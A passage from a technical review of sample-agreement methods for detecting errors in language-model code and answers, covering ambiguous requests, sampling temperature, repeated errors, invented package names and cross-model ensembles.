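The imaginary detector also does best on RepoCod, even though it has had no training. Multisampling ranked GPT-4o's tokens slightly better on MBPP+ than on RepoCod, as measured by AUROC. It still ranked lines best on RepoCod (0.75, compared with 0.72 on MBPP+ and 0.71 on LiveCodeBench), but with 149 faulty programs, a gap that small could be due to chance. For Qwen, RepoCod's lead over LiveCodeBench is 0.01.

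The rest of the lead may come from the labels. The 84 faulty RepoCod programs labelled from the reference solution needed an average of 135.4 edited tokens, compared with 44.1 for the 65 that a model patched, so those 84 supply about 80% of all the tokens labelled wrong on the benchmark. When code can be written in many ways, both the samples and the reference will differ from the main output, even if the main output was fine. Multisampling would then score well by predicting harmless differences that the labels count as errors.

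The two explanations can be separated, because they predict different results:

| Test | If exposure to GitHub explains the lead | If the labels explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Label the same programs with small patches instead of the reference text | The lead stays | The lead shrinks |
| Use repositories written after the training cutoff, labelled as before | The lead shrinks | The lead stays |

The relabelling could start with the 65 programs that a model patched, since they already have reference solutions. Each program can be labelled once from its patch and once from its differences from the reference, then scored with the same five samples. If multisampling predicts the differences from the reference much better than it predicts the small patches, the reference-based labels are inflating the result.

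The test on new repositories takes more work because the old and new functions would need similar difficulty and similar shares of faulty tokens. The comparison should use AUROC so that differences in base rate do not drive the result. Both explanations could be true at once. If GPT-4o had memorised parts of a project, its samples would agree on those parts and match the reference, so the new repositories should have small-patch labels as well as reference labels. New code also calls old libraries, which a model may know well. An open model such as OLMo would allow a more direct test, because researchers could count how often each API appears in its training data and check whether its samples agree more on common calls than on rare ones.

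## Disagreement without ignorance: vague requests, several right answers and sampling noise

Samples can differ even when the model isn't missing any knowledge. According to premise 2, a model's probability concentrates on one answer when the model has learned what belongs there, but some requests have more than one right answer. A model that knows every country in Europe can still name a different one each time someone asks for an example. Other requests leave out information the model would need to pick the right answer.

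### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from the request or from chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counts both ambiguous wording and several equally valid answers as aleatoric. Better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but even a perfect model could not resolve an ambiguous prompt, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

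The user can resolve ambiguity in a request, though. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) therefore replaces the two categories with three causes that call for different responses. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to answer. If several answers are right, the model can give any of them. If the request is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user meant.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to "sort the users", and each user has a name, a joining date and an account number. The request doesn't specify which of these to sort by, or in which direction. One sample sorts by name:

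```python
def sort_users(users):
    return sorted(users, key=lambda u: u["name"])
```

Another puts the newest users first:

```python
def sort_users(users):
    return sorted(users, key=lambda u: u["joined"], reverse=True)
```

Suppose that out of ten samples, four sort by name from A to Z, three by date with the newest first, two by date with the oldest first, and one by account number. The entropy over these clusters is 1.28. Now suppose another user asks for a precisely defined calculation that the model doesn't know how to do, and the model's ten programs also split four, three, two and one. The entropy is again 1.28, because it depends only on the sizes of the clusters.

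Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the programs would behave if the request were clear. Let *Y* be a program's behaviour and *Z* the reading of the request. Then

$$H(Y) = I(Y;Z) + H(Y \mid Z)$$

The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the part of the entropy that disappears once the reading is known, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is what remains on average. If the assistant writes the same program every time someone specifies the key and direction, all 1.28 comes from the vague request. The precise calculation has only one reading, so all 1.28 stays in $H(Y \mid Z)$. The original ten samples give only the total entropy, not how it splits between the two terms.

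Even the disagreement that remains doesn't always come from ignorance. Suppose the user asks for the newest users first, and two users joined on the same day. A program that uses Python's `sorted` keeps those two in their original order, while another program might put them in alphabetical order. Both programs do what the user asked, but they will end up in different clusters if the fuzzer generates repeated dates.

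### When two differing programs are both right

This matters for the theorem of Valentin and colleagues, under which half of the incoherence is a floor under the error. Suppose that programs from different clusters in the "sort the users" example give different outputs on every test list. The incoherence is then

$$I = 1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.70$$

and at least 35% of the programs should be wrong. Whether they are depends on the user:

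| What the user wants | Programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Names from A to Z | 60% |
| Newest first | 70% |
| Oldest first | 80% |
| Account number | 90% |
| Any consistent order | 0% |

The theorem holds in the first four rows, but the error there measures how often the model failed to guess what the user had in mind. It doesn't hold in the last row, because the proof assumes a single correct output and that request has more than one. A user who wants to compare two lists may need both in the same order and not care which order that is, so all ten programs are right.

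When a task has several acceptable outputs, a disagreement proves an error only if the two outputs cannot both be acceptable. Telling whether they can requires a fuller specification, and people often compare samples because they don't have one. He and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since valid programs may disagree where a specification allows more than one behaviour.

### How much agreement scores suffer

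The most controlled evidence comes from question answering. *Why Don't You Know?* used 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. In each set, one question has a single right answer, and another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. For example, it might ask about the first football club to win "those tournaments" without naming the three tournaments.

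The table shows how often five models answered correctly and how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. The last column combines ambiguous questions with questions that have one right answer. In that column, any answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong because the model should have asked for clarification.

| Model | Correct: one right answer | Correct: several | AUROC: one right answer | AUROC: several | AUROC: one right answer, plus ambiguous |
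|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 76% | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 77% | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 65% | 71% | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 85% | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 92% | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

Allowing several right answers weakened agreement as a sign of knowledge most in the two strongest models. If a question has *N* right answers and the model is equally likely to give each, each has a probability of only 1/*N*, so a right answer can look as doubtful as a guess. The paper suggests that small models may know only one of the right answers and repeat it, while larger models know several and vary. If so, the larger models disagree with themselves because they know more, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

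That explanation is still a conjecture. Gemma's AUROC fell by 0.066 and Llama 3.1 8B's did not fall, although the two models answered almost the same number of questions correctly. A direct test would be to ask each model to list every answer it knows, then check whether longer lists go with more varied samples. *MAQA* (2024), an earlier dataset of questions with several answers, provides some support. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that on this dataset, the probability of the most likely answer fell as the number of right answers grew, while the total probability of all the right answers stayed about the same.

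Ambiguous questions have a different effect, because models often settle on one reading and answer consistently. Gemma, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so the published figures can be used to calculate how well semantic entropy separated their answers to ambiguous questions from their right answers to clear ones. The AUROCs are about 0.71, 0.73 and 0.71, compared with 0.80, 0.85 and 0.73 for separating wrong answers to clear questions from right ones. Ambiguity therefore raised disagreement, but less than ignorance did for Gemma and Llama.

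The lack of requests for clarification may partly reflect the prompt, which discouraged questions by telling the models to answer in one sentence and to provide only the answer. A model in an ordinary conversation might ask more often.

Newer models have the same problem. With GPT-5.4, a measure based on the average similarity between samples scored 0.69 on questions with one right answer and 0.27 on questions with several (on the rejection scale, where 1 is perfect). With GPT-5.6, it scored 0.62 and 0.18. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, also found that uncertainty methods worked well on unambiguous questions but were close to random on ambiguous ones. They point out that most benchmarks for these methods contain no ambiguous questions, so published scores probably overstate how well the methods work on everyday requests.

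### Methods that try to separate the causes

One approach is to test the request separately from the answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, had a model reword each question 20 times, turned the rewordings into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how far the vectors spread out. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared volume that they span is

$$\det(V^{\top}V) = 1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$$

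The spread is 0 if the rewordings mean the same thing and 1 if their vectors are at right angles. A question such as "Who played Spiderman?" should have a large spread, because different rewordings may refer to different films.

The method identified ambiguous questions better than asking a language model directly, and better than semantic entropy over the same rewordings. It needed 100 labelled questions to set the threshold. Li and colleagues say that disagreement among answers reflects a model's limitations only after ambiguity has been ruled out. Their method can miss an ambiguity if the model writing the rewordings interprets the question the same way every time.

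Another approach estimates the two terms of the entropy equation. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes methods that generate several clarifications of a request and measure how much the output varies between them. For "sort the users", such a method would write out the possible readings and draw several programs for each. If the programs agree within each reading but differ between readings, the disagreement comes from the request.

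Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), put the model's earlier answers into the prompt and check whether its new answers shift. They reason that a model with no knowledge of its own will move towards whatever answer it is shown.

For example, suppose a model splits evenly between "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" when asked for a faction in the English Civil War, and also splits evenly between two names when asked who wrote an obscure book. Both entropies are 0.69. If the prompt mentions one of the factions, the model still splits evenly. If it mentions one of the authors, the model gives that name 90% of the time. The mutual information between the earlier answer and the new one is then 0 for the factions and 0.69 − 0.33 ≈ 0.37 for the author. (The figures are invented.)

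The result could depend heavily on how the prompt presents the earlier answer. A model might treat the prompt as a request for a different example and switch from Royalists to Parliamentarians. The answers would again depend on each other, which would look like ignorance. With code, a model shown an earlier program that sorts by name may reasonably treat that as the order the user wants.

A rough measure of ambiguity may be useful even if the causes of disagreement can't be separated cleanly. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to an uncertainty score improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested. But the method needs training examples labeled for ambiguity, which many fields don't have.

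### Turning disagreement into a question

Asking the user is often simpler than guessing why the samples disagree. In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this for code. A language model first writes some test inputs, and fuzzing adds more. The system then samples several programs at temperature 0.8 and runs them on these inputs. If all the outputs match, it returns one of the programs without asking the user.

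If any outputs differ, the system treats the request as ambiguous. It takes one program from each behavioural cluster and prompts the model to work out why the programs differ and to write questions for the user. For a request to sort a list, the question might be whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system adds the user's answers to the request and generates a new program.

With GPT-4, the system flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, three per task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, a net gain of about 42 tasks, or 30% of the number flagged.

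This gain probably overstates what clarification would achieve in practice, because the participants could see the task's unit tests, including the expected outputs. A real user seldom has such tests ready. In a larger experiment, a language model played the user and could also see the tests. GPT-4's success rate then rose by 7.7 percentage points on MBPP and by 8.9 on HumanEval. The gain was smaller on MBPP even though its descriptions average 14.5 words, compared with 67.7 for HumanEval, and so presumably leave more to clarify. This suggests that some of the benefit came from information in the tests.

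The system also treats all disagreement as a sign of an unclear request. If the request is clear but the task is too hard for the model, the user gets unnecessary questions. A simple extension would sample several programs again after the user answers. If they now agree, the request was probably the cause. If they still differ, either the model can't do the task reliably or the request is still unclear.

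### How temperature makes or hides disagreement

Temperature changes how often samples differ without changing what the model has learned. Suppose that at one point in a program, a model at temperature 1 gives `>=` a probability of 90% and `>` a probability of 10%. The chance of seeing the alternative in ten samples depends heavily on the setting:

| Temperature | Probability of `>` | Chance of at least one `>` in ten samples |
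|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 65% |

A low temperature can therefore make a model look certain when it also gives appreciable probability to another answer. Experiments on code show the same tendency, but it is weaker. Valentin et al. varied the temperature for GPT-4o and measured how often the samples disagreed on tasks with some error. He et al. varied it for GPT-4o mini on LiveCodeBench and measured the AUROC of DSDE, their graded distance from the main output.

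| Measure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks detected, MBPP | 54% | 71% | – | 81% |
| Tasks detected, HumanEval | 56% | 73% | – | 76% |
| AUROC of DSDE, LiveCodeBench | 0.779 | 0.844 | 0.853 | – |

At temperature 0.2, the samples agreed on nearly half of the MBPP tasks that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. At higher temperatures, they disagreed on many of these tasks. A single different output is enough for a task to count as detected, so a higher detection rate alone doesn't show that disagreement has become a better guide. AUROC is a stricter test because it falls if correct programs get high uncertainty scores. It also rose with temperature, but mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

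Part of that improvement may come from a change in the programs being scored. He and colleagues use the first sample as the main output, so raising the temperature also makes the main output more random. Some of its errors will then be slips that are easy to detect because the other samples don't share them. Gros and Devanbu avoid this by always generating the main output at temperature 0. Repeating the DSDE experiment with a fixed main output would show how much a higher temperature helps detect errors in a model's best attempt.

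At high temperatures, random sampling errors can be so common that agreement among samples no longer shows whether the model can do the task. Imagine a 110-token program in which each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the program at temperature 1. About 10% of samples would then contain such an error, compared with about 0.1% at temperature 0.6 and about 67% at temperature 1.5. At 1.5, most samples would be broken even if the model were fully capable of doing the task.

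### Other ways of drawing samples

No single temperature is best for every model and task. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested four older models on four sets of questions. Semantic entropy worked best for Falcon 40B at temperature 0.6 on trivia but at 0.3 on arithmetic word problems. For the smaller Falcon 7B, it worked best at 1.0 on the same trivia.

They therefore drew five answers to each question at five temperatures, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1. On average, the AUROC from mixing temperatures came within 3.8% of that from the best fixed temperature for each model and dataset, chosen with hindsight. A fixed temperature that had worked well on other models and datasets came within 5.3%, and one chosen at random came within 5.9%. If the best AUROC were 0.80, these would correspond to about 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so mixing helps a little when there are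 no labelled data for choosing a temperature.

When samples come from different temperatures, the share that agree no longer estimates the probability of an answer at any one temperature, so the score needs its own calibration. Mixing temperatures may also suit code less well than short answers. If the main output comes from temperature 0, a comparison sample at 0.1 will often be nearly identical to it and add little information.

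Beam search builds several outputs at once without random draws. It keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step and ends with a list of different outputs and their probabilities. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) used these outputs as comparison samples and weighted each by its probability. This avoids duplicates, which made up 30% to 50% of random samples when answers were two to four tokens long.

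In their example, a model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne. Five random samples all answer Canberra, giving a confidence of 100%. Beam search produces five different answers and gives Canberra a confidence of 90%, which is still far too high but at least reflects the alternatives.

Across six small models, beam search improved the agreement score between the main answer and the other outputs by 0.001 to 0.046 on the rejection scale. The advantage became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, so there is little reason to expect it for programs. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search with *M* outputs is more accurate than the same number of random samples if the outputs' combined probability is above

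$$1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

For ten outputs, that is 84%. Only 23% of trivia questions met this condition, although beam search can also do better without meeting it.

A program would rarely come close. In the earlier example of a 110-token program where the top token has a 99% chance at each step, the most likely version has a probability of about 33%. Changing one token to an alternative with a 1% chance gives another program with a probability of about 0.3%. The ten most likely programs would cover only about 36% of the total probability, and nine of them would differ from the main output by a token or so, perhaps just in a variable name. Random samples are more likely to include a different approach to the task. Beam search also needs access to token probabilities.

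### Acting on disagreement when its cause is unknown

A developer about to run a program can decide to check it without knowing why the samples differ. The program may be wrong because the model made a mistake or because it misinterpreted the request. The cause matters more when someone uses disagreement to compare models. A model that can produce several good solutions could rank below a model that can produce only one of them and always repeats it.

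Code also has an advantage over prose here, because running the programs reveals an input on which they differ. An assistant can show the user that input with both outputs. Suppose Ana joined in 2024 and Ben in 2025, and one program lists Ana first and the other lists Ben first. A user who wanted the newest first can pick the right output without reading either program, and a user who doesn't care about the order can ignore the difference.

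The same method works when the model makes a mistake. In the earlier task of counting marks of at least 50, the programs with `>=` and `>` return different counts for any list that contains a 50. The request determines which count is right, so a user who looks at both can spot the error.

None of this helps if all ten programs sort by name and the user wanted the newest first. The request is just as vague, but there is no disagreement to investigate. Training that makes a model's outputs less varied can make such cases more common.

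## Agreement without knowledge: errors repeated in every sample

A repeated error is a wrong answer that a model gives in all or nearly all of its samples. For example, a model might write ten programs that all sort by name when the user wanted the newest first. Every repeated error is an exception to premise 3, that a model's probability spreads over several answers where it has not learned what belongs. The more common these errors are, the less anyone can rely on agreement.

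### Facts that a model gets wrong every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

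This definition is strict because an answer can be very likely and still not appear in all 15 samples. An answer with a probability of 95% does so only 46% of the time, and one with a probability of 80% only 4% of the time. But the definition is also loose, because the low temperature makes agreement easier. At a higher temperature, some of these errors would have appeared alongside a different answer.

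As the models grew, scattered errors, which vary from sample to sample, became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a small model answers 1,000 questions with 300 scattered errors and 100 repeated ones, and a larger model answers them with 50 scattered errors and 100 repeated ones. The larger model gets 85% of the answers right, and the small one 60%. But disagreement among samples could reveal only a third of the larger model's errors, compared with three-quarters of the small model's. In the earlier formula, *b*, the chance that samples agree when the model has not learned the answer, rises from 0.25 to 0.67.

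The trend comes from two families of models released in 2024 and from short factual questions, so it may not hold for other models or other kinds of questions. It fits the law school test mentioned earlier, where frontier models made few mistakes but repeated them in all five samples.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether other methods could detect repeated errors. They built pairs of test sets with the same number of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all repeated errors in one set and all scattered errors in the other, and both sets included right answers for comparison. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and both datasets.

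| Method | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the repeated errors were chosen for the agreement among their samples, so hardly any right answer could score as more certain. The results for the other methods are more informative. Token probability was often close to useless, as expected, since a model that nearly always gives an answer must also give it a high probability. Probes got worse too, but they still ranked most right answers above most repeated errors.

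Tan and colleagues also had a second model read the question and the answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the first probe's. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors in every comparison, for example from 0.85 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA.

The second model didn't need to be large. When Qwen2.5-7B answered SciQ questions, a probe on its own activations scored 0.825, and a probe using only the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.813. Much of what the probes detect is therefore available to any model that reads the answer, and may not reflect uncertainty inside the model that generated it.

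### Programs that share a bug

In code, a repeated error is a group of programs that behave wrongly in the same way. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how often this happens on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. They drew six programs per problem from each of two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B. They ran the programs on the benchmark's hidden tests, grouped those with identical outputs, and kept the problems on which at least three of the six programs were wrong.

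Five or six of the six programs behaved identically on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. At most three of the six could be right, so the matching programs must have been wrong. If the share of matching samples were used as a confidence score, a wrong program would have received at least 83% on about half of the problems that Qwen3-8B mostly failed.

The figures leave out problems on which only one or two programs failed, where disagreement would have worked better as a warning. They also cover only easy problems, and a model may fail in more varied ways on hard ones. The hidden tests are thorough, though, so a developer with weaker test inputs would see even more false agreement. The result helps explain why Valentin and colleagues found errors on tasks with zero incoherence.

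One of the problems gives the program a list of numbers and a number *k*. The program must take numbers from the end of the list, one at a time, until it has collected every number from 1 to *k*, and return how many it took. For the list [4, 1, 6, 2, 5] and *k* = 2, it takes 5, 2, 6 and 1, so the right answer is 4.

Qwen3-8B wrote three different-looking programs for this problem, all with the same bug. Wei and colleagues describe the bug in two ways. According to the caption of their diagram, the programs count only the numbers between 1 and *k*, which would give 2 for this list. According to their main text, the programs don't count the last number, which would give 3. In either case, the three programs form one cluster and the entropy is 0, as if the model were certain.

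GLM4-9B's programs for the same problem were also wrong, but they returned positions counted from the front of the list. For this list they could return 1, because the last number needed has index 1 in Python. Combining both models' programs gives two clusters, and the disagreement between them is a correct sign of an error. A majority vote would still have failed, because none of the programs was right.

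### Invented package names

Programs often rely on packages, which are libraries that developers install by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. These invented names are a good test of premise 3 because anyone can check the registry to see whether a name is real. If a model is only guessing, the name should change when someone repeats the prompt. Repeated names are also a security risk, because attackers can register a name that models often invent and wait for developers to install it.

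The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment with 16 models. Churilov (2026) later replicated it on newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. In the original experiment, researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and some of the time in the other 18%. Premise 3 therefore held for about two in five inventions and failed completely for slightly more.

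The 43% may be too high, because some real modules miscounted as inventions look exactly like repeated errors. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods could count modules from a language's standard library as inventions. Python's `json` module, for example, comes with the language and so appears in no registry. For Python, this raised the measured rate of invention by up to 9.4 percentage points.

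Churilov found no standard-library modules among the supposed inventions, but did find many correct import statements. In Python, a package's import name can differ from the package name, as with `opencv-python`, which is imported as `cv2`. Correcting this and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A model that knows a real module will name it every time, so counting real names as inventions mostly inflates the group of names that appear in every run. Repeating the ten-run test with corrected lists would show by how much.

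The replication used the original prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In the original study, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore hardly improved, and the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed.

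Churilov's replication shows how often different models invent the same package name, but not how often a newer model repeats itself, because Churilov drew only one output per prompt. All five models produced the same 104 of the 2,282 distinct invented names. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. Five models guessing at random would almost never have invented the same names.

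Other counts seem to point the opposite way. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, searched real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found 285 invented Python modules, of which 210 (74%) appeared only once. For JavaScript, 13 of 21 invented packages appeared only once. (They also tested newer models, but their Python count for those can't be right, because it lists 132 one-off names among a total of 47.)

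These one-off names are weak support for premise 3, because the users were asking for different things. A name that appears once in the collection might come back every time if someone repeated that user's request. Counting distinct names also gives the same weight to a name that appeared once and a name that appeared forty times. In the original 16-model study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model, but a small number of shared names could still make up a large part of what users see.

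### Why samples agree on a mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors come from widespread misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, but they did not test these causes. A model that has seen a false statement many times learns it the same way it learns a true one, so its probability concentrates on that statement through the process that premise 2 describes.

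Churilov proposes two ways the shared package names could arise. Tutorials and forum posts may call a package by an informal name, and all developers of language models collect much the same tutorials. Models may also apply a real naming convention too broadly. For example, `@ember/service` looks like a package installable from npm, but it comes as part of Ember, a framework for building websites. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a registered package's name by a single character, so many look like slightly misremembered real names.

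The programming language Rust shows a similar pattern. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 2,794 programming tasks and checked the crates (Rust packages) in their code. The models invented crates at similar rates, and changing the sampling settings made little difference. The inventions followed four recurring patterns of confusion. For instance, Rust writes paths to external crates and to modules in much the same form, so a model can easily treat part of the standard library as a separate crate.

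Stricter sampling had little effect on invented names in Rust, and in the 16-model study, excluding improbable tokens slightly increased them. This is what we would expect if the false name is often the model's most probable choice. If most invented names came from unlucky draws of improbable tokens, stricter sampling should have reduced them.

The prompt is another shared cause of errors, because every sample starts from it. If a specification contains an easily misread phrase, the model may misread it the same way in every sample. This may explain Qwen3-8B's bug, since "How many numbers did you take to collect 1 to *k*?" is easy to confuse with "How many of the numbers you took were between 1 and *k*?" A prompt can also contain the mistake itself. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, the rate of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points. They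 tested only small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

Post-training can turn an error that appears in some samples into one that appears in nearly all of them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human preferences or on problems with checkable answers. This often makes its outputs less varied. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Five samples would all be wrong 8% of the time. If post-training raised the probability of the wrong answer to 95%, they would all be wrong 77% of the time. Training on that question would reward the right answer, so the risk is greatest for questions unlike those in the training set.

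In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more problems at least once when given many attempts. So on some problems, the original model occasionally found the right answer while the trained model failed on every attempt.

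The effect may depend on how the model is trained. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed at every attempt. Neither study measured whether the wrong answers had become more alike. Counting the clusters of wrong answers before and after training would test this directly.

### Programmers who worked separately and failed together

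Long before language models, engineers of safety-critical systems hoped to avoid repeated errors by getting programs from independent sources. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

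Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for one specification, a simplified system for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

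Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On a few inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when precision is limited. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. Working separately did not prevent these shared failures, because they came from the difficulty of the problem itself.

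Samples from one language model have far more in common than those students did, since they share their training as well as the specification. But failing together does less harm to multisampling than to a majority vote. When two programs fail on the same input, their disagreement still reveals a problem unless both return the same wrong output.

### Comparing different models

A natural remedy is to draw samples from more than one model. Wei and colleagues replaced six programs from one model with three from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B. The share of mostly failed problems with a dominant wrong behaviour fell to 6%, from 31% and 49% with the single models. With three programs from each model, a cluster of five must contain programs from both, so the two models rarely produced the same bug. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed in different ways, because on some of these problems one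 model may have been right all three times and the other wrong all three times.

Their score, ensemble semantic entropy, averages the cluster shares of the *L* models and takes the entropy of the result. It splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H_\ell + \text{JSD}$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the semantic entropy of model ℓ on its own, and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the models' distributions differ. The equation is the same one that earlier split entropy by the reading of a request, except that the choice of model replaces the reading. Sampling repeatedly from a single model leaves out the JSD term.

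In the problem about collecting numbers, suppose that each model's programs all behave alike, but the two models have different bugs. Each model's entropy is then 0. Averaging the two models' shares gives each bug a half, so the ensemble entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, all of it from disagreement between the models. If both models had written the same bug, the ensemble entropy would also have been 0.

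The table shows the correlation between uncertainty and the average share of hidden tests passed on LiveCodeBench, with 12 programs per problem in every case. A correlation closer to −1 is better.

| Models | First model alone | Second model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
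| Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-8B | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |

Wei and colleagues mostly compare each pair with its first model, which makes the gains look larger than they are. Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B together were hardly better than GLM4-9B alone, and the two strongest models together were slightly worse than gpt-oss-120B alone. The comparison is also imperfect because each score has to predict the correctness of the programs in its own pool.

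Mixing models helped much more with the decision to accept or reject a program. Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepted 5% of the wrong programs, and measured what share of the right ones it accepted. Adding a second model raised that share from 39.6% to 72.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 18.0% to 48.9% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and from 40.5% to 60.4% for gpt-oss-20B.

The single-model figures show the effect of repeated errors. When the system was allowed to accept 10% of wrong programs instead of 5%, the share of correct programs it accepted almost exactly doubled for two of the models, from 18.0% to 36.0% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 40.5% to 80.8% for gpt-oss-20B. This probably means that more than a tenth of the wrong programs tied for the lowest entropy, with all 12 samples behaving alike. A threshold must accept or reject all tied programs together, so the published figures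 would be points on a straight line between accepting none of them and accepting all of them. The doubling disappears when the system combines two models, as expected if the mixture breaks most of those ties.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, applied the same idea to text. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning. If $\bar{s}_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity among one model's answers, and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$ is the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models, then

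$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{self}}, \qquad U_{\text{between}} = \bar{s}_{\text{self}} - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$$

Their total uncertainty is the sum of the two, $1 - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$. The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out, so the total measures only how much the model's answers differ from the group's. Suppose a model always says that BMW makes the Volvo B58, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.2 to the group's. Its own samples give an uncertainty of 0, and the comparison with the group adds 0.8.

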